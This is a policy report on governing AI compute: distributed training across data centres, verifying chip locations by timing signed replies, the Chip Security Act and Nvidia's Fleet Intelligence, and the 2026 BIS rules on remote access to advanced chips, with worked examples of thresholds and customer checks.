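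Distance is evidently the smaller problem. A network carrying six petabits per second would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. The arrangement is feasible on paper, but no one has built anything close to it. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because a network of sites has more points of failure, is harder to engineer and needs permits from many authorities.

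Researchers are also reducing the amount of data that sites have to exchange. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Douillard and colleagues at Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across distant sites about as fast as with all the chips in one place. Ordinary data parallelism was more than 10 times slower over the same distances. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the sites as four American regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about a millionth of the speed in Epoch AI's design. The model was far smaller than today's largest models, so the result doesn't show how well the approach would work for them.

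### Thresholds that count one site at a time

A threshold applied to each site separately can miss such a system altogether, just as the American order of 2023 could have missed a cluster split between two data centres. None of Epoch AI's 23 sites would reach a threshold of 1 gigawatt, though together they draw 10 gigawatts.

A lower threshold would record the sites but still understate the system's capacity. All 23 sites would be far above the American order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Officials would receive 23 reports averaging about 9 × 10^20, but they would not see that one job could use 2 × 10^22 unless they knew to add the reports up. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would bring in much smaller sites, but officials would still have to add up the reports.

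The obvious correction is to count connected sites as one, and the American rule of 2026 on remote use has a test for "linked data centers". Any such test has to define a link. If sites count as linked only while they are working together, the result may change from week to week, since Microsoft can give Atlanta and Wisconsin one job in March and separate jobs in April. Counting all sites that could work together may merge most of a large cloud company's data centres into a single entry, which would do little to help an official find one training run. A minimum connection speed would separate dedicated networks from ordinary ones for now, but it will become a poorer test if training comes to need less bandwidth.

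Modelling in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) suggests that training can exceed regulatory thresholds while each site stays below proposed registration thresholds, at extra cost. The paper proposes chip registries, whistleblower programmes, inspections, and registration thresholds that take account of a cluster's memory as well as its computing power. Chip registries are particularly suitable because distributed training is less efficient and so needs more chips in total, and a registry of individual chips includes them however their owner divides them among buildings. The largest published run of this type used about a hundredth of the compute of the runs modelled as feasible, so the exact costs at that scale are very uncertain, though the general conclusion is less so.

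Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, however, argues that governments should still be able to keep track of who trains the leading models in the near future. Ordinary home connections are a poor substitute for dedicated fibre. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimates that plain data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek's V3 at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. But several groups have trained models with billions of parameters over the internet by exchanging less data.

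Transformer expects tracking to become harder as developers turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The attempts can run separately, so the sites running them depend less on fast links to each other. The companies that now train leading models this way are mostly well known and use sites that are too large to hide. For these companies, the difficulty is recognising which registry entries belong to the same job, and developers could simply be required to declare this.

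## From 2024: checking where a chip is

Leading developers might declare which sites they use, but smugglers would not. A chip's location in a registry is only the owner's claim until someone checks it. Random inspections can check a few thousand of these claims a year. A newer proposal would check every online chip, as often as officials like, by sending it a message and timing the reply.

Brass and Aarne set out the method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They first considered using GPS or internet addresses instead. GPS signals don't reliably reach chips inside a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. An internet address is poor evidence because an owner can route traffic through another country. A short reply time is harder to fake, since no signal can travel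 faster than light.

### Turning a delay into a distance

The test needs a trusted server at a known address, called a landmark, and a secret key stored inside the chip. The landmark sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature, which only a holder of the key could have produced, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

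The delay sets a maximum distance:

D = v × T ÷ 2

where D is the distance, v the speed of the signal and T the time for the round trip. Light covers 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km in glass fibre. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent 5 going each way, so the chip is at most 1,500 km from the landmark, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through fibre.

The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to sign. If signing takes 2 milliseconds and the round trip takes 10, the landmark measures 12, and the two limits grow to 1,800 and 1,200 km. Detours also add to the measured time. Brass and Aarne describe how a message from Moscow to New York might travel 11,050 km through Stockholm and Munich, although the straight line is about 7,500 km. These delays widen the area in which the chip could be, but they cannot make a distant chip look close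 to a landmark, so a landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply.

Several landmarks narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 5 milliseconds and one in Bangkok gets a reply in 13. If the signals travel through fibre, the chip is within 500 km of Singapore and 1,300 km of Bangkok, which leaves much of peninsular Malaysia and a little of Sumatra. With many well-placed landmarks, recent algorithms have reached a median error of under 10 km.

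Export officials can manage with less precision, because they only have to show that a chip is outside China and other restricted countries. Brass and Aarne use real internet delays to illustrate this. A Japanese company buys a chip, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka:

| Where the chip really is | One-way delay to Osaka | Maximum distance through fibre | Maximum distance in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
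| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The nearest part of China is about 1,000 km from Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km away. If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in fibre, the Tokyo chip narrowly passes and the Shanghai chip fails, so officials would investigate it. If the test assumes the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip also fails, although its owner is honest. Brass and Aarne suspect that this stricter test would often fail honest owners, perhaps more than half the time. A landmark in Tokyo would fix the problem in this case. They estimate that several dozen landmarks worldwide would be enough to rule out restricted countries as a chip's location, with the densest coverage in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe.

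### How an owner could cheat

The stricter test is meant to catch smugglers with unusually fast connections. Much of the 24-millisecond delay between Shanghai and Osaka comes from the indirect routes of the public internet. A smuggler could rent private fibre on a direct path and cut the delay to about 7 milliseconds, but that is still too slow for the chip to pass as being in Tokyo. A radio or satellite link could in theory take 4.5 milliseconds, slightly less than a chip that really is in Tokyo needs. Brass and Aarne think this might not work in practice, because converting the signal at each end takes time.

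Short distances are a more serious weakness. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland. To rule out Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive the chip's reply within 1 millisecond, including the time for signing. A chip moved across the border might look like one still in Poland with a slow connection.

A registry makes this kind of cheating much harder. If officials know only that a chip should be outside Russia, a smuggler can pretend it is in any nearby country. But if the registry lists the chip in Canada, the smuggler has to imitate delays from Canada. Smugglers would therefore need chips registered close to where they meant to use them.

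They could also attack the equipment. Brass and Aarne cite research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted the apparent location by about 700 km. Anyone who extracted the key from a chip in Shanghai could also give it to an ordinary computer in Tokyo, which would answer in the chip's place with the response times expected from Tokyo. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their physical peculiarities instead of stored keys. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, which may be weak evidence that the method could tell a million chips apart.

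A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so officials would have to treat a long gap in replies as a reason to send an inspector. Avellar and Grunewald note that timing gives little information about chips during shipping and storage, before installation. Smugglers often divert chips at this stage. According to Erich Grunewald in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), a shell company or distributor typically imports them legally into a country such as Malaysia, then relabels them and ships them to China.

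### Tests on real chips

The basic exchange works on an Nvidia H100. *The Chip Security Act*, a policy paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, describes a prototype that used only off-the-shelf software and took a small team of generalist software engineers a few weeks to build. The team used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer, so a government might not have to install its own.

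Two people familiar with Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company already tracks the location of its AI chips for security. But Google controls those chips and has no reason to deceive its own system. The H100 prototype shows that a chip can sign a challenge and a server can time the reply, but not how many honest owners would fail the check across thousands of data centres, or how often a well-funded smuggler would pass it.

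### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and eight representatives from both parties introduced it in the House on 15 May, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before export. The techniques had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*.

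Exporters would also have to tell BIS if someone diverted a chip or tampered with it, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. The Commerce and Defense Departments would study stronger measures, such as protection against tampering or ways to slow a chip down. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the government could require these measures within two years.

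The White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location checks in July 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff reported in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the version passed by the House lacked comparable chip provisions, so the outcome depended on negotiations between the two chambers.

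Support for the Chip Security Act grew that month because of the controversy over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company suspected of diverting chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days after reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed to include the act in the final defence package, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported. Congress still had to pass the package and the president to sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act looked likely to become law.

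### Signals, inspections and sworn statements

The bill does not insist on timed signals. Companies could also satisfy it through site inspections or sworn statements about where their chips are, according to Infobae, an Argentine news site that summarised a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Eastland likewise describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The Commerce Department's choice among these methods would matter a great deal, because they differ in cost, coverage and the trust they require:

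| | Timed signals | Inspections | Sworn statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $2.5–12.5 million for landmarks | About $11.8 million for 5,000 mail-in checks | Mainly the companies' staff time |
| Coverage | Every chip that is online | A sample, whether online or not | Every chip the owner chooses to list |
| What officials must trust | The chip's key and the landmarks | The inspectors, and the identity of the chip they see | The owner |

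In September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signals were the cheapest of the three, Infobae reports. This is most plausible when signals are compared with inspections. Brass and Aarne estimated that a signal system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. At the top of their price range, 40 landmarks would cost about $380,000 in the first year. A later estimate from their institute, cited by Transformer, was much higher. It was for 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, which gives the range in the table.

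At the upper end, signals would cost slightly more in total than Fist and Grunewald's inspection programme, but far less per chip. Spread over 1 million chips, $12.5 million comes to $12.50 each, against about $2,360 for each chip inspected. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of signals, because a random sample can reveal a large diversion without covering the whole stock. Signals could cost less than sworn statements only if the work of compiling the statements is counted.

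Sworn statements are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Whoever signs a false one risks prosecution, which should deter an established company, but a shell company may no longer exist by the time officials discover the lie. If the Commerce Department accepted sworn statements alone, the claims in a registry would remain unverified.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials use signals to find suspicious chips, then ask for a video tour or visit the site. Video costs less than a visit, but an owner could stage the tour or fake it with AI.

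### What the chip industry and Nvidia have said

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked for a full study of technical feasibility before Congress legislated.

"Untested" reasonably describes signals as a defence against determined smugglers, because questions about false alarms and stolen keys remain unanswered. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because even if signals proved unreliable, companies could apparently comply through inspections, which already take place. Some critics also object to the 180-day deadline because major changes to chip designs take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied in Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key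 is already in its processors, so new software might be enough.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia privately agreed that it could be done. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives responded to the technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and his account is weak evidence by itself, but it fits what Nvidia has since done with its own software.

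That software is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia announced in December 2025. Customers use it to monitor the condition of their chips, and it can indicate which country each chip is in. It was optional at first, and Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia confirmed the location feature to Reuters but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. In October it told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion of chips that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had.

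On 30 November, days before Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records would support BIS audits. Nvidia also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

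These are useful concessions, but the tool's coverage is small. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, while Megaspeed alone may have bought as many as 120,000. The new requirement applies to cloud companies, so it could miss the distributors and shell companies that Grunewald describes. The Chip Security Act would cover them because its requirement applies to the exported chip, whoever buys it.

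Nvidia's record on site checks is also open to question. According to John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee and supports the Chip Security Act, Nvidia's general counsel told the committee that he knew of no checks after delivery on H200 chips that the company had sold to China under licence. Moolenaar's account appears in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia made a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party*.

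### Privacy, security and foreign customers

Critics compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s whose built-in keys would have let police read private messages. The government dropped it after public protest. In 2025 Chinese officials raised similar worries about Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia replied that they contained no back doors or "kill switches". Nvidia feared that it would lose foreign customers' trust if its chips were tracked.

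A landmark can check roughly where a chip is without seeing the customer's program, model or files, so supporters have a good answer to the charge that the signals would expose customers' data. The chip signs a random number, and its reply reveals its identity and its rough distance from the landmark. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says it explicitly prohibits back doors like the Clipper Chip's.

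The current bill would let the government locate a smuggled chip but not disable it. Customers may still worry about later restrictions. The bill as introduced orders a study of ways to slow chips down, and Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before it could operate. A foreign government deciding which chips to buy for the next decade could reasonably take those plans into account.

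The software creates a security risk, because hackers could attack a program that accepts outside messages. A military or research cluster with no internet connection could not reply to those messages, but the bill is flexible enough that such a site could presumably choose inspections instead.

Opponents also expect tracking to help China's chipmakers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to control American communications satellites as munitions. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts. He argues that the chip bills could have the same result. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI processors in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. These figures undercut a common reply from supporters, including the CAIS Action Fund, that Huawei can make only 200,000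 a year.

The satellite comparison fits the Chip Security Act less well than it fits the other bills in the defence package. The 1998 law subjected satellite sales to the same export rules as missiles, whereas a location check still lets the sale go ahead. It could even allow more sales. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if Washington could confirm where chips were, it would have less reason to extend export controls to countries it suspects of passing chips on.

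### A correct location and an unknown user

If all of this works and Birch's 4,000 chips in Malaysia respond to a landmark in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, they are at most 600 km away through fibre and cannot be in China. But if the reseller Dogwood then replaces its Brazilian client with a developer in Shanghai, as in the earlier example, the chips still respond in 6 milliseconds, so the check does not detect the change.

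The new developer sends commands from about 3,750 km away, so a round trip takes at least 37 milliseconds, but the commands travel over a separate connection that the landmark does not time. More landmarks would locate the chips more precisely without revealing anything about the developer.

Ansari observes that export controls rely on an ability to detect diversion through third countries and to stop restricted parties from getting the same computing power through the cloud, but provide neither. Location checks would help only with diversion. They might increase demand for rental, because a Chinese developer who found smuggling riskier would have more reason to rent chips that stayed in Malaysia. Congress included provisions against remote use by Chinese AI companies in a different part of the defence package, the AI Overwatch Act.

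## 2026: United States rules on who may use chips remotely

While Congress was still debating how to locate chips, BIS issued two rules on who may use them remotely. The first, in January 2026, let American companies sell more powerful chips to China if the buyers screened their remote users. The second, in November, restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries and required sellers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves.

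### A condition on sales to China

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to sell certain chips to China and Macau, starting on 15 January. The change applied to Nvidia's H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, and to comparable and weaker chips.

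The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales will not leave American customers short. For each product, it may ship at most half as many units to China and Macau as it ships for use in the United States, so domestic sales of 1 million H200s would allow up to 500,000 to go to China and Macau. Independent testers in the United States must also verify the chips' performance.

The rule as printed in the Federal Register also requires the buyer to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. For example, a Chinese cloud company with licensed H200s would have to keep out organisations on the Entity List. The 2009 opinion had put the rental of computing power outside export law, but BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and it used this condition to restrict who can rent computing power from the buyer.

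The condition relies heavily on the buyer, which would have to turn away Chinese customers to satisfy a foreign government and would keep the customer files itself. BIS would have trouble checking the buyer's compliance inside China. According to Representative Moolenaar, Nvidia's general counsel knew of no checks after delivery of the H200s the company sold under license.

### The November rule

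*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, meaning that BIS put it into force before considering public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue the rule.

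The main provision is § 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, if the seller knows they are going to a data centre that provides or will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to "covered" companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and its usual licence exceptions do not apply.

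The provision applies to data centres in every foreign country. It binds foreign owners as well as American exporters, because the United States claims authority over these chips after they leave the country, even when a foreign company builds them into its own servers.

BIS says it wants to keep covered companies from training or running models that could support weapons development, espionage or cyberattacks. The threshold covers both training and running, so a data centre doesn't have to work out which one a customer is doing, a task that made earlier monitoring proposals difficult.

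### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

BIS did not translate the threshold into hardware. The calculations in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) give these quantities:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
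| Nvidia rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |

WilmerHale calls the new threshold "notably low". The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw about half a megawatt. Executive Order 14110 would have required reports only on clusters of about 101,000 H100s or more, on the strictest count. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold.

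Whether the threshold is too low depends on what BIS wants to prevent. At 40 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26, so a customer below the threshold could hardly train a leading model. But it could adapt existing models or run a finished one for many users.

The threshold measures capacity, regardless of how long the customer has it. As worded, it would apply to a covered company that rented 800 H100s for a weekend but not to one that rented 700 for two years, although the second company could do about 320 times as much computing.

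### Linked data centres

Suppose a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from Birch in Malaysia and another 100 from its cluster in Japan. The Malaysian chips have 11.08 million TPP and the Japanese ones 1.58 million. Neither figure exceeds the threshold, but the total of 12.67 million does. BIS uses the total if the two sites are "linked data centers".

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be physical or digital. In the earlier example, Birch's scheduler moved Elm's job from Malaysia to Japan, so Birch's sites would probably count as linked.

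This test depends on what the network does rather than on a minimum connection speed, so it should stay useful longer than the definitions of 2023 and 2024, but its limits are vague. For example, two cloud regions might share a login system and copy each other's backups but never work on the same job, and it is unclear whether they would count as a unified whole.

BIS will probably have to answer this question soon, because companies are building networks between sites. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) reports that Google intends to treat a whole campus as a single system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect more distant sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they sell to covered customers from the rest.

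A customer could still divide its work among unconnected providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten, it would have 7,000 chips and 111 million TPP without exceeding the threshold at any of them, and the rule doesn't require anyone to add up the rentals. Training one model across all ten would be awkward, but running separate jobs or serving users would not.

### Which customers count

It is unclear whether each covered company has its own allowance of 12 million TPP or all of them share one. BIS's summary of the rule refers to data centres that supply "companies", but its fuller description of the new control refers to access for "an entity". Lawyers' accounts differ in the same way. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that companies within the rule's scope receive, which suggests a shared allowance, but National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*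 (2026) refers to access for "a company".

A shared allowance fits the rule's purpose better than a separate one for each customer, which would let an operator rent out a large data centre to Chinese customers, at 700 H100s each, without ever needing a licence under § 744.24. Until BIS settles the point, a cautious operator will count all its covered customers toward a single allowance.

That would greatly increase the number of customers an operator has to check. Fifty Chinese companies with 16 H100s each would exceed a shared allowance, just as two with 400 each would, so the operator could not ignore small accounts. If all of a global cloud company's foreign regions counted as linked, the company would need a licence to rent covered customers more than 757 H100s in total across those regions.

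The headquarters test considers the parent of the company that signs the contract, so it covers a Portuguese subsidiary of a Shanghai developer. BIS also wants data centres to find out whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls a customer "directly or indirectly", so that companies cannot avoid the test through spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS may be stretching the meaning of "ultimate parent" to include control as well as ownership. If so, a Singaporean start-up with a large Chinese investor might be covered even though it has no Chinese parent company.

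The rule also applies to computing that somebody else does "for" a covered company. BIS explains that this includes a customer from another country that trains models for a covered company, helps train them, or provides models to it. If Elm's insurance client were in Shanghai instead of Brazil, the rule would apply to Elm's rental.

The wording about providing models could apply very broadly. Many developers sell access to a finished model to thousands of businesses. If a few of those businesses were Chinese, BIS would have to decide whether to count all the computing behind the model towards the threshold or only the share used to serve the Chinese customers.

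### Checking the customer's customers

A seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", which export law defines broadly. To show that it lacks knowledge, the seller must now obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give that information to BIS. The server manufacturer that supplies Birch would therefore have to ask what Birch knows about its reseller, Dogwood.

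Elm is one step further away. The note that sets out these duties mentions only the data centre's customers, but the rule also covers access through an intermediary. WilmerHale expects that sellers will need to check more distant customers more closely. A seller that asked about Dogwood but not about Dogwood's clients would be taking a risk.

If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS treats this as a warning sign and presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. The seller must then either resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence. The 2009 opinion had left providers with no reason under export law to ask where their customers were from, and this presumption gives them one. Birch's confidentiality agreement with Dogwood would now make it harder for Birch to buy more chips.

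The presumption is probably the rule's most effective way to get information from foreign companies, because most of them want more chips. It is less effective against a data centre that supplies a complete but false list of customers, because the seller judges that list and wants to make the sale.

A colocation operator like Cedar could list only its tenants. WilmerHale reads the licence requirement as applying to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, so the duty should fall mainly on Birch, which has customer files.

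### Chips that change use without moving

The 2023 control did not cover customers who signed up after the chips were delivered. BIS now treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)". The owner or operator needs a licence for this, even though the chips stay in the same racks. So when Dogwood replaces its Brazilian client with a developer in Shanghai, Birch may need a licence if the developer gets access to more than 757 H100s.

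Sellers that ship without a licence must warn owners of this, in writing or otherwise. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the notice must specify which later uses require a licence and who must obtain it.

Data centres that already supplied significant computing to covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. A pending application would apparently not be enough to continue past that date. BIS warns that an operator that carries on without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which could limit its supply of new chips.

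### Recommendation systems and US-headquartered buyers

BIS exempts computing that covered companies use only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products and content for online shops and social media. The exemption does not apply to systems that generate new content, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS.

The difficult word is "exclusively", which BIS applies to both the design and the use of the system. A social media company could use the same rented chips to rank videos during the day and train a chatbot at night. The data centre would not normally see the code, so it would have to rely largely on its customer's word to classify the work.

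A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS sees a high risk that buyers in these countries will divert the chips. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties. Birch would need a licence for its next delivery to Malaysia even if all its customers were Brazilian.

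Recipients whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States do not need this second licence, provided the seller reports each month's shipments by the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, a report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any additional end users, the product and its TPP, the quantity and the date. § 744.24 has no such exemption for American companies, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to serve covered customers above the threshold.

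The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its control on exporting model weights. It also removed the "Data Center Validated End User" authorisation, which required inventory logs and half-yearly reports. BIS gained monthly figures on some shipments but lost a programme designed to track chips after they arrived. Its general programme for approving foreign buyers remains.

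### The older control's 50 per cent test

BIS also reinterpreted the control of October 2023, which covers chips exported to other countries "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now says this includes chips for a data centre where such a company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". Either control can therefore require a licence when the other does not:

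| H100s that one covered customer rents | TPP | Share of the chips | New control | Older control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 of 2,000 at one site and 100 of 500 at a linked site | 12.67 million | 32 per cent overall | Licence | No licence |
| The same chips at sites that are not linked | 11.08 million and 1.58 million | 35 and 20 per cent | No licence | No licence |
| 600 of 1,000 at one site | 9.50 million | 60 per cent | No licence | Licence |
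| 5,000 of 20,000 at one site | 79.16 million | 25 per cent | Licence | No licence |

The customer with 600 chips is well below 12 million TPP but uses most of the site. BIS's phrase contains no minimum size, so on its face a Chinese company that rents 9 of the 16 chips in a small server room would also be the primary user.

A percentage test depends on what counts as the whole. If Birch's 1,000 H100s are in a building where other tenants have 9,000 more, the Chinese customer uses 60 per cent of Birch's chips but only 6 per cent of the building's. An operator might also bring a customer's share below half by installing more chips, without reducing the customer's computing power. The fixed threshold of 12 million TPP is harder to avoid in this way.

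### What reaches BIS

The November rule makes companies collect a great deal of information, but most of it stays with sellers and data centres. BIS receives it in five main ways:

| Route | What prompts it | What BIS can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | A sale or a change of use that needs permission | The proposed transaction, and the customers behind it if BIS asks |
| Monthly report | Shipments to US-headquartered companies in the five countries | Who received how many chips of which kind, and where |
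| Recommender report | Use of the exemption | Which covered company uses the computing for recommendations |
| Request for records | A suspicion or an audit | The customer checks that a seller collected |
| Voluntary disclosure | A company's belief that it broke the older control | Past rentals |

The monthly reports come closest to a registry. They would show how many chips an American company had received in Malaysia, which is part of what the Malaysian trade minister had asked Washington for. However, they record deliveries and are not required to include serial numbers or a later count of the chips on site. It is also uncertain whether "any additional end users" includes people who later rent the chips.

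The inquiry into Megaspeed shows how a request for records works in practice. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, dated 16 November 2026. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

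BIS could obtain detailed records before the November rule, but it had to suspect a company first and then request them through the company's supplier. The rule should make such requests more productive, since sellers will hold information about the data centre's customers as well as its purchases. That information won't routinely go to BIS.

Suppose Birch already has its 4,000 H100s in Malaysia and Dogwood rents 600 of them to a developer in Shanghai. The rental is below 12 million TPP and well under half of the site's total, so Birch needs no licence and BIS may not learn about it. If Dogwood raises the number to 1,000, Birch has to apply for a licence, and BIS can learn about the developer. The names of the customers who use the other 3,000 chips remain in the two companies' private files.

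The rule does not cover renting chips located in the United States. National Law Review points out that § 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and that a chip installed in an American data centre has not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Texas without a licence under this rule, though sanctions or other restrictions might still apply. The customer-identification rule proposed in January 2024 would have required the Texan provider to verify that customer's identity. The November rule covers Birch, which the earlier proposal did not, because its coverage depends on the chips rather than the provider's nationality.

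### The dispute over legal authority

BIS drafted the new control as a restriction on chips, which it clearly has authority to regulate. A manufacturer that ships servers to Malaysia is exporting goods, and export law has long restricted shipments based on their intended use. The argument for the rule is therefore strong as applied to future deliveries.

The rule's legal basis is weaker where the chips have already arrived and the owner only signs a contract with a new customer. WilmerHale argues that requiring a licence for the service itself would be a significant exception to the 2009 opinion, and doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises every part of the rule. It also notes that BIS does not say which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift for existing data centres. An operator that depends on American chips may well comply anyway, since BIS can refuse future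 shipments however a court rules on past rentals.

The Remote Access Security Act would have given BIS a firmer basis for its rule by extending the 2018 law to cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. BIS had campaigned for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power. This weakens the case that BIS already had the power but doesn't disprove it, because an agency may want Congress to confirm an authority that companies would otherwise challenge.

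BIS's claim about the past is more doubtful. BIS says the 2023 control "is not, and has never been limited" to chips delivered to Chinese companies, and it advises companies that broke the control to disclose this voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says companies in the restricted countries could rent the chips in other countries before November.

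BIS has a reasonable case where a data centre ordered its chips to serve one Chinese tenant. The 50 per cent figure is harder to defend as a rule that companies should have followed since 2023. According to Holland & Knight, it appears in the preamble of the 2026 rule, while the wording of the control itself is only "for an entity". The 90-day transition adds to the confusion, because a data centre that rents 900 of its 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company may have broken the older control, on BIS's reading, but has until February to apply under the new one. If it made a voluntary disclosure, it would be admitting that business many lawyers thought was lawful had been a violation.

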